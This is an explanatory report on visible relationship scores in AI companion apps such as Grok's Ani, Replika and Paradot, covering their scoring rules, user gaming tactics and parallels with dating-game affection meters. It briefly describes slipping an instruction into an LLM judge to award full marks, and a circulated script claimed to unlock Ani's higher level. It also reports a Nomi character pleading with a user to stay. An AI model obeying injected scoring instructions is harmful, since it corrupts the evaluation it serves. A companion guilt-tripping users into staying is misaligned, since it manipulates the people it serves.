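# What happens when AI assistants show users a relationship score they can raise

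## What is a relationship score, and which assistants show one?

A relationship score is a number, bar or level that an AI product displays to represent the user's relationship with an AI character, and that the user can raise. Most appear in companion apps, which are built around a continuing relationship with a character that plays a friend, mentor or romantic partner. The user raises the score by chatting, coming back the next day or paying for something, and the app unlocks new features or behaviour at certain levels.

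Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, shows a relationship score in its companions, which xAI added in July 2025. The first two, as Desmarais (2025) reported for Euronews, were Ani, a young woman drawn in the style of Japanese animation, and Bad Rudy, a red panda that insults the user. Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that reviews media and technology for families, tested Grok from November 2025 to January 2026, using accounts that posed as teenagers aged 13 to 17. Its *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) describes two game-like devices in the companions. One is a relationship level, which rises as the user spends time talking to the character and does things the character "likes". The other is a streak, a count of consecutive days of use that the user loses by missing a day. Keeping up a streak unlocks clothing for the character.

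The testers also received push notifications inviting them to resume a conversation, and noted that only paying subscribers get full access to the companions. Common Sense Media concluded that the levels and streaks create dependency. This is an inference from the design, because the testers recorded what the product did and did not follow real teenagers over weeks of use. Their account of the design itself is solid as of January 2026. The overall rating of Grok as an "unacceptable" risk for teenagers rests on much else, including sexualised images of real people and age checks that any teenager can get around.

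### What counts as a relationship score

A relationship score differs from the other things a companion app tracks because users can see it and raise it, and something depends on it. Passing a threshold usually unlocks content, a behaviour or a feature. Grok's users can clearly see and raise their score, but whether anything depends on it is a little less clear. Common Sense Media ties the clothing to the streak and mentions "unlockable content" alongside the relationship levels, but does not say which level unlocks what.

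A relationship score gives users a target only if they can see it. Suppose a developer keeps a closeness variable inside the program, so that a character grows warmer after the fortieth conversation, but never displays it. The user may notice the warmth and like it, but with no visible figure and no known distance to the next level, they have little reason to send ten more messages tonight to reach that level.

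A visible number that never changes, such as a compatibility percentage that an app displays once at sign-up, may flatter or disappoint users at first but has no further effect on them. A visible number that changes but unlocks nothing is closer to a step counter. Some people will still try to raise it for its own sake, which is one reason this boundary of the definition is less clear than the others.

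People most often confuse a score with plain memory, because both make a character seem to grow closer over time. *Explaining companion chatbot* (Rijo, 2026) describes a typical companion as a large language model (the kind of program that generates a chatbot's text) with three layers around it: a description of the persona, a store of memories, and humanlike cues such as typing indicators and programmed pauses. The memory store lets the character ask on Thursday how Tuesday's job interview went. But a stored fact, such as that the user has a sister in Leeds, has no level for the user to raise. An app can have a rich memory without a score, or the reverse.

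A streak is similar to a relationship score, but it counts consecutive days of use and can be lost in a day, whereas a level built from accumulated points may never fall. Grok's companions use both, which gives a user who wants everything on offer a reason to talk a lot and to talk every day. In-app currency, the virtual money that many companion apps give out or sell, is less similar. Users often earn it by the same actions, such as opening the app each morning, but they spend it, and apps don't present the balance as a measure of friendship.

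This doesn't establish whether the character itself changes at a higher level. The app may add the score to the text that the language model reads before it writes a reply, or it may use the score only to unlock more outfits. Users may not be able to tell which.

### Some background concepts

Gamification is the use of game elements such as points, levels and streaks in something that is not a game. Language-learning and fitness apps made it familiar, usually with the stated aim of helping people keep up a habit they already want. In a companion app, users earn points for conversation and affection in a simulated relationship instead of for learning vocabulary or exercising.

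A parasocial relationship is a bond that someone feels with a media figure or character who cannot return it as a person would. Researchers first used the idea in the 1950s to describe television viewers who felt they knew a presenter. AI characters complicate the idea because they reply to users by name and at any hour. A relationship score also shows the user a measure of how well the relationship is going, which television never did.

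A relationship score is a proxy for closeness, meaning a measurable quantity used in its place, as an exam mark is used to represent knowledge of a subject. A program can count messages and days, and it can use a classifier to judge whether a message was kind, but it cannot directly measure how close anyone feels. Proxies work tolerably well until people start trying to improve them directly, which users can do with a score they can see and raise.

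Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a common way to train chatbots. People compare replies to the same message, a second model learns to predict which replies they prefer, and training adjusts the chatbot to produce replies with high predicted ratings. That rating is also a proxy, and a company could supplement or replace it with other signals, such as how long users keep chatting.

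### An audit of five companion apps

*Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026), an audit by a team centred on Trinity College Dublin, looks beyond Grok to popular companion apps more widely. The team recorded features that encourage attachment or may manipulate users, and found relationship levels among them.

They started with the apps in an earlier market survey, kept those available on the Google Play Store, and added any others that appeared when they searched the Irish and British versions of the store for "ai companion" in November 2025. From the resulting list of more than 130, they kept apps that focus on simulating a relationship and let the user customise the character to a fair degree, then chose the five with the most users: Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi. Because the selection favours widely used apps, it cannot show how common relationship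 levels are across the whole market. Rijo cites a count of 337 revenue-earning apps in that market in mid-2025.

One researcher then played the user in each app, following a fixed script on a factory-reset Android phone while recording the screen. In the first round, the user opened an account and created a character. In the second, still without paying, the user sent a few messages, tried memory, voice and image generation, and clicked through the settings, shops and mini-games. In the third, the user bought a small amount of in-app currency, subscribed, explored everything that had been behind the paywall, and went through the steps for cancelling. The researchers also left each app alone for 4 hours and for 25 hours to see what notifications arrived and how the character greeted the user afterwards.

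The whole team annotated the first round together as training. Two researchers then annotated each app independently and met to merge their notes. They did not aim for full agreement, because the main reason for using two annotators was to miss less of a complicated interface.

Of the 575 resulting annotations, 171 concerned anthropomorphism, such as characters that claim to feel hunger or propose going out for coffee, and 55 concerned stereotypes and erotic content. Another 276 concerned dark patterns. Rauh and colleagues use an established definition, under which a dark pattern is an interface that changes users' options or manipulates the information they get, to the designer's benefit and at the expense of users' welfare, whether or not the designer intended this. Most of the remaining annotations recorded crashes, bugs and poor output.

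Linky, Paradot and Replika each have a levelling system that tracks the user's relationship with a character. Certain actions bring the user closer to the next level, and new levels unlock features, including greater "intimacy" with the character. Paradot's units are "relationship points". The annotators also saw Paradot move the user up a level suddenly and without explanation, and they recorded this as core functionality that the app fails to explain.

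| App | Relationship level | Daily reward for opening the app | Dark-pattern annotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replika | Yes | Yes | 63 |
| Linky | Yes | Yes | 59 |
| HiWaifu | None found | None found | 53 |
| Paradot | Yes | Yes | 51 |
| Nomi | None | None found | 50 |

The last column adds the three groups of dark patterns that Rauh and colleagues counted separately. This total is a rough measure, since annotators have more to record in an app with more screens.

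The three apps with relationship levels are also the three that give users virtual currency for the first visit of the day. Linky also has daily tasks, slot-machine mini-games and user leaderboards. Because levels come with other incentives, if Replika's users were more attached than Nomi's, or opened the app more often, nobody could attribute the difference to the level alone.

The other is Nomi, which has no levels, games or shop. It is still among the five most used apps of its kind, so a companion app evidently does not need a visible score to attract users. An app without a score can still pressure users, including through what its character says. Nomi received almost as many dark-pattern annotations as Paradot, and when the researcher said they planned to unsubscribe and delete the app, Nomi's character pleaded with them to stay and said it would "miss you deeply", though this was a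 single message in a single test.

The annotators disagreed about whether level-gated features are manipulative in themselves. In an open category for dark patterns that the existing questions had missed, they disputed 11 of 89 annotations, about 12 per cent, which was twice their average rate of disagreement. The disputed examples include gating features by the user's "level", virtual currency for inviting friends and certain advertisements inside the app. The annotators all recognised the mechanisms but disagreed about when a common design becomes manipulative.

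People can reasonably disagree about whether locking content behind a relationship score is a dark pattern. Video games have locked content behind levels for decades, and most players understand and enjoy the arrangement. In a companion app, though, the locked content may be a warmer or more intimate version of a character the user has grown fond of, which puts a different kind of pressure on the user. Whether the design is a dark pattern depends on whether it reduces the user's welfare. A researcher who tests an app with a script can establish that a gate exists and that it favours the company, but the audit could not establish whether users end up worse off because it did not observe any.

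Rauh and colleagues argue that relationship levels create incentives to keep simulating a relationship, with the ultimate aim of generating revenue, and that this contradicts the apps' claims to offer realistic social practice or a calm, safe space. The contradiction argument has some force, since human friendships have no visible measure of progress. Their claim about revenue is also plausible, given how much of each app they found to be devoted to selling, but it is an interpretation of the design. The audit contains no company documents or sales figures linking the levels to income.

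The audit's walk-throughs were short, and Rauh and colleagues say they could not explore mechanics that unlock only at higher levels. The audit therefore covers the early levels, not what a Replika or Linky user encounters after half a year, when the score is high and the user has more to lose by leaving. The findings also describe the market as it was in November 2025, and apps in it change constantly and popular ones shut down.

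### General-purpose assistants

Relationship scores suit companion apps because the relationship is the product. Rijo contrasts these apps with general assistants, which answer a question before the session closes. Grok, a multi-purpose chatbot with companions added, is the exception among the large general-purpose assistants in having a relationship score. ChatGPT, Claude and Microsoft's Copilot have no known relationship score or streak as of late 2026. It is less certain whether Google's Gemini, Meta AI and Amazon's Alexa have either.

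OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* for late September to the end of October 2026 mention no relationship score, though they describe agents that have a good deal in common with a companion. In those weeks OpenAI introduced "dots", always-on agents that remember the user, keep working between conversations and can text the user unprompted. It also gave users a shareable profile showing a short biography and their activity. The only score in the notes is a credit score, which American subscribers can now track in ChatGPT. They can raise it, but it describes their standing with lenders, not their relationship with the assistant.

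OpenAI tracks streaks in Codex, its tool for writing software. According to OpenAI's *Governance* page for Codex, administrators can rank the users in their organisation by "current streak", as well as by measures such as credits and threads. A third-party program, documented on Socket's *codex-usage-analyzer* page, also lets individual users read their current and longest streaks, in days, from their own accounts. The streak measures use of a work tool rather than a bond with anyone, though a programmer could feel some pressure to keep it going, especially if a manager is looking at the ranking.

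Yearly summaries are another borderline case. MacRumors' *ChatGPT Now Has a 2025 Year-End Summary Feature Like Spotify Wrapped* (2025) describes a recap that gave users their busiest day, their number of chats, an "archetype" based on how they use ChatGPT, and an "award". This resembles gamification, but the recap comes only once, at the end of the year, so users have no running figure to raise.

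Microsoft has tried a character without a relationship score. In October 2025 it introduced Mico, an optional animated figure for Copilot that listens, reacts and changes colour with the conversation, and described the assistant as supportive without being sycophantic (Microsoft, 2025). The announcement presents the colours as a reaction to the interaction, not as a measure of the relationship. Mico has since appeared in Microsoft's *Frequently asked questions about retiring Copilot features*.

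*Claude Reflect is here* (Mehrotra, 2026) describes a dashboard that Anthropic, the maker of Claude, launched in July 2026 to track a person's habits with the assistant over time. Like a relationship score, the dashboard turns users' conversation history into something they can look at, but it then prompts them to consider whether they want to cut back.

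## How does a message become points, and how can users game the rule?

When a user sends a message to a companion app with a relationship score, the app writes a reply, and a component called the scorer works out how many points the message earns. The scorer may be a few lines of code that count messages or a language model that judges the conversation. The app adds the points to a stored total and updates the bar or level on the screen. Some apps also use the total to choose text for the prompt given to the language model that writes the replies, so the character may sound different at a higher score. If the total has passed a threshold, the app unlocks an outfit, a feature or a behaviour. The user sees the result and decides what to send next.

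According to Replika's *What is XP and how does it work?*, users earn experience points (XP) "simply by chatting", with no daily limit, and enough XP takes them to the next level. At each new level, users also get coins, for example 20 at level 3, and subscribers get gems as well, according to Replika's help page on its virtual currency.

Replika subscribers have also been able to level up faster than non-subscribers who sent the same messages. *Understanding the Benefits and Challenges of Using Large Language Model-based Conversational Agents* (2023), a study of Replika as mental well-being support, describes a paid plan that gave subscribers more XP for their conversations. At the time, levels unlocked new personality traits, new topics and a larger memory for facts about the user.

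Replika tells users that the character will know them noticeably better by level 30 and be well established by about level 50. The improvement probably comes more from the conversations than from the level. Someone who reached level 30 by sending "hi" over and over would have given the app very little to remember.

An app can also influence what the user sends next. Replika shows users entries from the character's "diary", and Rauh and colleagues found that some entries seem to prepare users to discuss certain topics and disclose more about themselves.

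### A five-axis affection system

Companion companies rarely explain how their scoring works, but the developer of a chatbot called Suzune has done so on the blog WaifuStack. Suzune's users never see the numbers, so it doesn't have a relationship score in the sense used here, but it has every other part of the loop.

The language model that plays each Suzune character rates the user from 1 to 10 on trust, affection, respect, excitement and devotion. During a conversation, it can call the function "update_evaluation" with five new values and short notes on its impression of the user, recent events and what the character wants. In the developer's example, trust goes up from 5 to 6 after the user remembers the character's birthday. Ordinary code then resets any value outside the range to 1 or 10 and saves the result to a file so that the relationship carries over to the next session.

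Before every reply, the app copies the five numbers and the notes into the prompt. It also averages trust and affection into an "affinity" value, which determines a set of rules for the character:

| Affinity | Stage | Rules in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Below 3 | Strangers | Formal language, no romance |
| 3 to 5 | Acquaintances | Occasional informality, no declarations of feeling |
| 5 to 7 | Close | Informal language, romance and spontaneous selfies allowed |
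| 7 and above | Deep trust | The character shows vulnerability and reveals secrets |

Besides these stages, some thresholds trigger a one-off instruction. When affection reaches 4, for instance, the prompt gains a passage that lets the character occasionally use casual language. This is meant to keep the character from changing abruptly between messages.

With trust at 6 and affection at 5, affinity is their average, 5.5, which makes the pair "close". (The developer's sample prompt labels the same values "acquaintance", apparently by mistake.) Respect, excitement and devotion don't count toward affinity, so a user who knew the formula and only wanted to reach the next stage could ignore them and concentrate on seeming trustworthy and likeable.

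WaifuStack's developer admits that a model which rates its own feelings can be inconsistent or game its own scores, but accepts this because scoring messages by sentiment from outside the model makes progress feel mechanical and predictable. The developer hides the scores from users, expecting that they would otherwise try to raise them instead of having a genuine conversation. The post doesn't compare this design with one that shows the scores.

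### Counters, classifiers and judges

Suzune scores messages with a language model, while Replika, going by its help page, uses something closer to a counter. A third option is a classifier, a program that learns, usually from examples people have labelled, to sort messages into categories such as kind, rude or personal. These methods differ in how much of a message they can take into account.

| Scorer | What it can detect | What it misses | A cheap way to game it |
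|---|---|---|---|
| Message counter | That a message arrived, and when | Everything about its content | Send many very short messages |
| Classifier | Wording that resembles kindness, rudeness or disclosure | Much of the context, and whether the words are true | Reuse phrases that earn points |
| Language model as judge | Tone, relevance, originality and repetition across a conversation | Whether the user means it | Send varied, warm messages, perhaps written by another chatbot |

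A counter is at least consistent and easy to understand. A judge model can give no points for a hundred copies of "hi", but it may give the same message 4 points one day and 6 the next. The user's words also become part of the judge's prompt, so a user could try to slip in an instruction to award full marks. Developers can make this harder, but they can't keep the user's words out of the prompt, because the judge needs them to score the message.

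All three scorers work from what the user typed. If someone writes that they have missed the character all day, a judge can assess how affectionate the sentence is and whether it fits the conversation, but it can't check whether the claim is true.

### How Grok's Ani awards points

The relationship level that Common Sense Media recorded in Grok's companions is well documented, but how Ani awards points is less certain. The most detailed evidence is *Grok Companion Extracted Params*, a file from the GitHub user cyoungberg that appears to contain the settings Grok's app uses for its companions. xAI did not publish the file, but it is probably genuine, because its description of Ani matches a copy of her prompt posted elsewhere almost word for word, and 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* reported that Grok's website was exposing persona prompts, including hers.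 That report doesn't cover the scoring rules, however. The file probably dates from the companions' early days, because it lists Ani and two versions of Rudy but none of the later characters.

In this file, Ani's scorer is a language model acting as judge. It receives a short profile of Ani, the conversation so far and one of three sets of instructions, depending on the stage of the relationship. These are the main awards and penalties:

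| What the user does | Neutral stage | Interested stage | Intimate stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greets Ani | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Makes ordinary conversation | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Is creative, kind and curious about her | +3 to +6 | +4 to +7 | +3 to +4 |
| Talks about their own life, hardships or dreams | +1 to +3 | +2 to +4 | +1 to +2 |
| Makes light romantic comments | +5 to +10 | +6 to +12 | +2 to +4 |
| Makes sexual compliments | No award listed | No award listed | +5 to +10 |
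| Is inappropriate for the stage | −5 to −10 | −8 to −14 | Not listed |
| Is rude or off-putting | −3 to −8 | −4 to −10 | −3 to −10 |

Repetition lowers the score by 1 to 3 points, but only in the interested stage. Asking Ani to perform an action, such as a spin, leaves the score unchanged, so users can't raise it by tapping the app's suggested commands. The criteria all concern the user's behaviour, yet each set of instructions ends with an instruction for the judge to assess the assistant's latest response. An affectionate reply from Ani might therefore raise the score even if the user had written something dull.

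The score runs from 0 to 100 in five bands, each with a line about how Ani should speak, and the app inserts the current band's line into her prompt. She sounds a little sad from 0 to 5 and curious up to 35, and she is open to sexual topics above 75. A separate setting locks a change of outfit until level 3, which requires 200 experience points. Since the score stops at 100, those points must be a different quantity or a running total, but the file has no formula connecting the two.

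The copy of Ani's prompt in *xAI Ani System Prompt* contains neither a scoring rule nor a score. It describes Ani as "crazy in love", committed, codependent and extremely jealous, although an earlier line has her chat as if she and the user had just met. So a new user with hardly any points is already talking to a character instructed to be a girlfriend.

That page has the prompt in English and in Chinese, with one relevant difference. In English, Ani should answer in a happy, curious voice because she is interested in the user. In Chinese, her voice is soft and the user is starting to notice her. The line may change with the user's level. The difference alone would be weak evidence, because the versions also differ in other ways, such as whether Ani can search the web. But cyoungberg's file has a placeholder at exactly this point in the prompt, and the two lines match its "neutral" and "interested"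 bands. The inference about the live app is therefore fairly strong, though it relies on copies that third parties posted.

Unofficial guides usually give Ani five levels and a range of −10 to +15 points, but they disagree about what the range measures. CyberLink's *Complete Guide to Ani* treats it as the range of the affection score, whereas AI Companion Blog (2026) applies it to each message. Neither reading exactly fits the extracted rules, in which the largest award is 12 points and the largest penalty is 14.

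Some details in anigrok-info.pages.dev's *Grok's Ani* match the file. The guide lists 3 to 6 points for creativity and friendliness, 5 to 10 for light flirting and 1 to 3 for personal stories, the same as the file's first-stage figures. It also lists up to 15 points for "sensory-themed dialogue", which the file doesn't mention. The guide may draw on the same leak or on another version of the settings, so the match doesn't count as independent confirmation.

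The evidence for the unlocks is also weaker than the guides suggest. anigrok-info.pages.dev and Tech Dev Notes' *Ani* both list a lingerie outfit at level 5, and the latter adds that the user has to ask for it. But the extracted file lists an outfit change at level 3. xAI may have moved the threshold, or these may be different outfits.

Citing similar online guides, The New York Times' *Elon Musk gambles on sexualised AI companions* reported that Ani and a male companion, Valentine, reward long conversations, sharing hopes and dreams, and remembering earlier topics. Under the extracted rules, ordinary conversation is worth 0 points, so a longer conversation only gives the user more chances to send something that earns points.

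### A hundred points in five minutes

Suppose an app awards 1 point for each message and 5 points for a personal disclosure, which it detects with a simple classifier. At 100 points, it unlocks a warmer version of the character.

The designer presumably wanted to encourage openness by awarding 5 points for a sincere disclosure and only 1 for an empty message such as "ok". But a disclosure takes 2 minutes to write and "ok" takes 3 seconds to send, so disclosures earn 2.5 points a minute and "ok" earns 20. A user who only wants the unlock can reach it in 5 minutes by sending "ok" a hundred times, compared with 40 minutes for twenty disclosures.

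Computer scientists call this kind of problem strategic classification. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models it as a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a rule that accepts or rejects people. Contestant sees the rule and may change the information Jury will judge, though this takes effort or money. Jury wants to classify people correctly by what they were like before the change.

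"Strategic Classification" opens with a school that notices that pupils from homes with many books do well. If the school starts admitting children by the number of books at home, parents can buy books that nobody reads. In the paper's model, the applicant, called Contestant, gets 1 for acceptance and −1 for rejection, so turning a rejection into an acceptance is worth 2. Contestant makes the change if it costs less than 2.

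Jury can allow for this in advance. Suppose the school wants homes with more than 100 books and each extra book costs a family 0.05. Families will buy up to 39 books to get in, since 40 would cost 2, which is all that getting in is worth. The school can set the bar at 140. A family with 101 books will buy 39 more and pass, but a family with 100 would need 40 and so won't buy any. Hardt and colleagues prove that for a broad class of costs like this one, an efficient algorithm can learn a rule that is close to the best possible. On spam data from a Brazilian review site, their method beat a standard classifier even with only a little gaming.

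Raising the bar helps the school because families start with different numbers of books, but users of a new companion app all start at zero. If the invented app raised its threshold to 1,000 points, users would need 50 minutes to reach it with empty messages and almost seven hours with disclosures. Fewer people would bother, but sending "ok" would still be eight times as fast, and sincere users would have the most extra work. Unlike the school, the company might not mind, since the extra work is time spent in the app.

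Hiding the rule doesn't solve the problem for long either. Hardt and colleagues point out that information about a classifier can leak, and that outsiders can often work out the rule from its decisions. A visible relationship score makes this especially easy. If the bar moves after each message, users can test which messages raise it and compare their results online.

### When a rule rewards real effort

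People can change their behaviour to suit a rule without gaming it. A pupil who studies because there is a test on Friday is doing what the teacher wants. In *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018) ask which rules lead people to put in the effort the evaluator wants.

In their model, a person divides a limited amount of effort among several actions. Each action raises one or more features, such as a test mark, and the evaluator sees the features but not the actions. If the person can take effort out of the desired action, put a smaller amount into other actions and keep every feature at least as high, no rule that rewards higher features will get them to choose the desired action. Otherwise, some rule will work, and a simple weighted sum of the features is enough.

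In their classroom example, a student is graded on a test and homework. Suppose each hour of studying adds 2 marks to both, an hour of cheating adds 3 marks to the test, and an hour of copying answers adds 3 to the homework. Dishonesty raises either mark alone faster than studying does. But matching one hour of studying on both takes 40 minutes of cheating and 40 minutes of copying, or 80 minutes in total. A teacher who weights the two marks properly can therefore get the student to study. If cheating and copying each added 5 marks an hour, matching an hour of studying would take only 48 minutes, and no weighting would get the student to study.

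The invented app's designer can fix its first problem by giving disclosures more weight, because an empty message raises the message count but not the disclosure count. A user can send forty empty messages in the two minutes that a disclosure takes, so a disclosure has to earn more than 40 points to be the faster way to earn points. At 50 points, two disclosures would unlock the character in four minutes, while a hundred empty messages would still take five.

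This works only as long as users can't fake disclosures. If the company replaced the counter and classifier with a language model that awards nothing for filler and up to 10 points for warmth, sending "ok" a hundred times would earn nothing. But a user could type an insincere compliment in about 15 seconds, so ten would take two and a half minutes, half as long as the old trick. Ten sincere messages at two minutes each would take twenty minutes. Users in a hurry would fake affection, gratitude, personal troubles and curiosity about the character's invented childhood.

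Awarding more points for warmth would not discourage faking, because a fake message earns the same award as a sincere one and takes an eighth of the time to write. By Kleinberg and Raghavan's test, the designer needs to score another feature that sincerity improves more than faking does. One candidate is consistency over several weeks, since a user who mentions a real sister doesn't have to remember invented details about her. A user who invents a sister could still ask another chatbot to keep track of those details.

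The extracted rules for Ani also give more points for some kinds of message than others. If the app adds the judge's points directly to the score, a user at the bottom of the neutral band needs 30 points to move clearly into the next one. That takes three to six light romantic comments, or ten to thirty messages about the user's own life. In the intimate stage, romantic comments drop to 2 to 4 points and sexual compliments earn up to 10. A user who chooses messages for their points will flirt first and talk about sex later, even if they wouldn't otherwise have done so.

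Penalties can also discourage things that users have good reason to do. Kleinberg and Raghavan cite the writer Virginia Eubanks, who argues that when a child-welfare risk tool counts a family's use of public services, families may avoid food stamps or public housing for fear of a high-risk label. The stakes in a companion app are much lower, but a user who is annoyed with Ani and expects to lose 8 points for rudeness has a reason not to say so.

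Whether this counts as gaming depends on what the evaluator wants, which isn't obvious in a companion app. A teacher wants the pupil to learn, but a company may be content with any message that keeps the user in the app. A user who sends "ok" a hundred times to get a new outfit has arguably harmed nobody. But the score then doesn't measure closeness well, and the user may be the only person who thinks it does.

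Kleinberg and Raghavan assume that people know the rule and respond to it perfectly. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) instead models people who may not fully understand the rule or what affects what, and who try to pass a threshold with reasonably high probability rather than always raise their score. Both changes bring the theory closer to companion apps, where users rely on contradictory guides and can make less effort once they have unlocked what they wanted.

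A reviewer on Replika's App Store page, who had used the app since 2018, disliked a small box that showed the points for each message, especially when the award fell from 20 to 1, because it misled users into thinking they had said something wrong. Users who believe this may change what they say, even if they aren't trying to game the score and the drop had nothing to do with their words.

### Tactics that users have tried

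The clearest sign that users tried to get around Ani's levels is a script shared on X. Know Your Meme's *Grok Ani AI Companion* records that on 14 July 2025 a user claimed to have found a way to put Ani into a "LVL 5" mode and posted suggestive lines for others to send her. Tech Dev Notes gives the same date for Ani's launch, so people were looking for shortcuts from the first day. The post is good evidence that a script circulated but weaker evidence that it worked. The lines may have raised the score, or they may only have led the model to act as if it were higher.

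There is less evidence for automation. The guide at anigrok-info.pages.dev mentions that users have set up custom GPTs (tailored versions of ChatGPT) to chat with Ani and raise her affection while they do something else, but it includes no demonstration. The idea is plausible because a language model can keep producing the warm, varied messages that this kind of judge rewards, and faking them this way would take the user almost no effort.

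Replika looks like the easiest app to game, since it awards XP for chatting and sets no daily limit, but there is little solid evidence that users farm XP with empty messages. There is better evidence that users treat levels as goals. *Technically Love* (2026) collects Reddit posts about AI romance, including one, filed under technical issues, in which a Replika user at level 11 asks what level they need to reach for the character to become "more realistic". The user evidently expected a higher level to bring a better companion, but they may have planned to get there by ordinary conversation.

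Some users skip the scorer. In *Affection System Commands*, nancho (2025) offers a block of text that users can paste into their profile on a character-chat service. The text makes the character display an affection level at the end of every reply, and the user types in the starting value.

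## What do visible meters do to players' choices in games?

People who have a chatbot show an affection level are borrowing from dating games, which have used such scores for decades. The player courts a character, the game tracks how much the character likes the player, and a high enough score brings a date, a kiss or a happy ending. The closest controlled evidence comes from experiments at Macquarie University in Sydney on a related device, the morality meter, which rates players as good or evil.

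### Affection meters from Tokimeki Memorial to otome games

Konami's Tokimeki Memorial made dating simulations popular in Japan in 1994. Players progress by raising statistics and meeting each character's requirements, as if working through a checklist. Western studios later added romance to role-playing games, usually as a side story to a war or a quest. According to Popverse, the romances in Dragon Age and Mass Effect use the same mechanics as True Love, another classic Japanese dating simulation.

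Brierley-Beare, in *The Language of Digital Love*, describes how several big-budget games handle a character's feelings:

| Game | What the player sees | What pleases the character | What the player can get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable | A heart above the character's head, which grows | Kind acts and presents | Marriage, children, occasional gifts |
| Dragon Age: Inquisition | Notices such as "Solas greatly disapproves" | Remarks that suit the companion's views | A closer relationship, in some cases a romance |
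| Fallout 4 | Notices such as "Piper liked that" | For Piper, picking locks and showing mercy | A closer relationship, in some cases a romance |
| Grand Theft Auto IV | Hints on a dating website inside the game | The right clothes, car and venue | Clothing discounts, help avoiding arrest, health boosts |

Fable's heart is the closest of these to a relationship score, because players can watch it grow and know what it leads to. The notices in Dragon Age: Inquisition and Fallout 4 show players whether a character's opinion has risen or fallen, and roughly by how much, but not the total.

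Brierley-Beare argues that players of games like Dragon Age change the beliefs they express to suit whoever they are courting, instead of choosing a partner who shares their beliefs. Solas, an elf, likes to hear elven culture praised, so a player who wants to please him will praise it. In Grand Theft Auto IV, one girlfriend gets angry if the player beats her at darts or bowling, which gives the player a reason to lose on purpose. This account of the incentives is convincing, but it is based on an analysis of the games, not a record of what players chose.

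Otome games are romance games made for women. MediaCommons' *Time Manipulation, Public Discourse, and Otome Video Games* explains that a successful relationship usually leads to a happy ending, and a failed one to a neutral or bad ending in which the heroine may be left alone. Chinese studios have added card collecting. According to *Parasocial Interactions in Otome Games* (Gao, Guo and You, 2025), players collect character cards through tasks and events, then upgrade the cards to unlock text messages, phone calls and dates with the male leads. A card's level partly reflects the player's effort in collecting, so it measures affection more loosely than Fable's heart does. But it unlocks more contact with the character, and more intimate contact, much as a companion app's score does.

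### The "kindness coins" argument

The main criticism of affection meters is called "kindness coins", after a saying that girls are not machines that pay out sex once someone has put in enough kindness. According to Represent Me's *Kindness Coins*, the saying inspired Arden's short game *Kindness Coins* (2013), which Arden made for an event where people had a weekend to produce a dating simulation.

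Arden's game reverses the usual roles. The player is Florence, a young demon at a party, and John, who joined the music club only because she is in it, acts like the hero of a dating simulation. When John tells Florence that she owes him her attention, the player chooses from three replies. According to Kotaku Australia, the replies are fragments of a single angry sentence, and whichever one the player picks, Florence tells John that he isn't entitled to her love or time.

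The designer Michelle Clough made the same criticism of blockbuster games at the Game Developers Conference in 2022. According to Axios' *A possible solution to video games' romance problem* (2022), she described players filling an invisible meter with pleasant dialogue choices and gifts until the other character responds with a flirtatious comment, a kiss or a sex scene. She therefore objects to the exchange itself, even when the number is hidden. Displaying the number makes the exchange easier to see and plan.

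Romance in a game can be transactional even without a visible meter, as it is in Skyrim. In Brierley-Beare's example, the player brings a trader called Ysolda a mammoth tusk and puts on an amulet that signals interest in marriage. Ysolda then agrees to marry the player, whatever else the player has done. Afterwards she gives the player shop profits and cooks meals that restore health.

Critics differ over how much harm this does. A review of Dragon Age on the games site Sidequest (2015) complains that romance in games often comes down to choosing the right options and gifts to earn a sex scene. The reviewer thinks the game echoes bad ideas about relationships that people already have, rather than giving players an unrealistic idea of romance. This claim is more modest and easier to defend than the claim that affection meters teach people to expect sex or love in return for kindness.

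Affection meters also have defenders. Brierley-Beare cites Alexandra Lucas, who argues that rewards for romance encourage players to use real social skills and empathy. Brierley-Beare also cites a critic, Leonid Moyzhes, who argues that such incentives depersonalise the partner and make the relationship mechanical. Lucas's argument is stronger when players earn approval by paying attention, as they do when they find out what Solas cares about, than when they earn it with a present anyone could buy.

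Another defence is that players know the convention and use the meter as information. A scripted character has a limited range of expressions and can't answer "Did I upset you?" unless a writer has planned for it. A notice such as "Piper hated that" gives the player this missing feedback. Clough herself accepts that simple systems should stay in some games, since many players are busy and don't want to work hard just to kiss a favourite character.

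There is some evidence that players see these systems as design choices. In *Designing Romance and the 'Playersexuality' Debate*, Tomlinson (2024) followed Reddit discussions of Dragon Age for about two years and of Baldur's Gate 3 for eight months. Players debated characters who will love any player who chooses them. Some liked the control this gave them, but many wanted characters to have their own preferences and be able to turn a player down. These players had evidently noticed the mechanic, but Reddit users may think about game design more than most players do, and players can still be influenced by a system they understand.

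One laboratory result bears on whether the habits carry over to real people. *Virtually in love* (Koike, Loughnan and Stanton, 2023) reports three studies in which heterosexual women played romance games. In the last, each woman then met a man working with the researchers, and playing the game did not predict how she behaved towards him. This counts a little against the strong version of the kindness-coins argument. But the researchers looked for flirtatious behaviour, not a feeling of being owed something, and the argument is mostly about men.

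### Games that charge in time

In Mystic Messenger, a mobile otome game, players earn characters' affection by giving the game their time. The story takes 11 days and runs in real time, so the characters' group chats open at set hours and the phone buzzes when a character sends a message. A player who misses a chat can join it only by spending in-game currency, which, as Kotaku Australia notes, the game also sells for real money.

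Ganzon (2019), in *Investing Time for Your In-Game Boyfriends and BFFs*, describes this as a simulation of emotional labour, the work of attending to other people's feelings. She argues that the game reinforces the idea that women should nurture others and turns the player's leisure time into a commodity. Some players cheat, and Ganzon interprets their cheating and how they discuss it as light resistance and a way to take back control of their time. Ani's users looked for shortcuts on her first day, perhaps partly because they were impatient with a similar demand on their time.

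Some players welcome daily log-ins. Gao and colleagues interviewed 25 Chinese women who had played otome games for at least six months, and one called logging in daily "crucial for keeping our communication alive". Her remark could also describe a Grok streak, but she presents the log-ins as care for the relationship rather than as a condition for a reward. The researchers recruited through popular posts about the games on the social network Xiaohongshu, so they heard mostly from enthusiasts and probably missed players who had tired of logging in every day.

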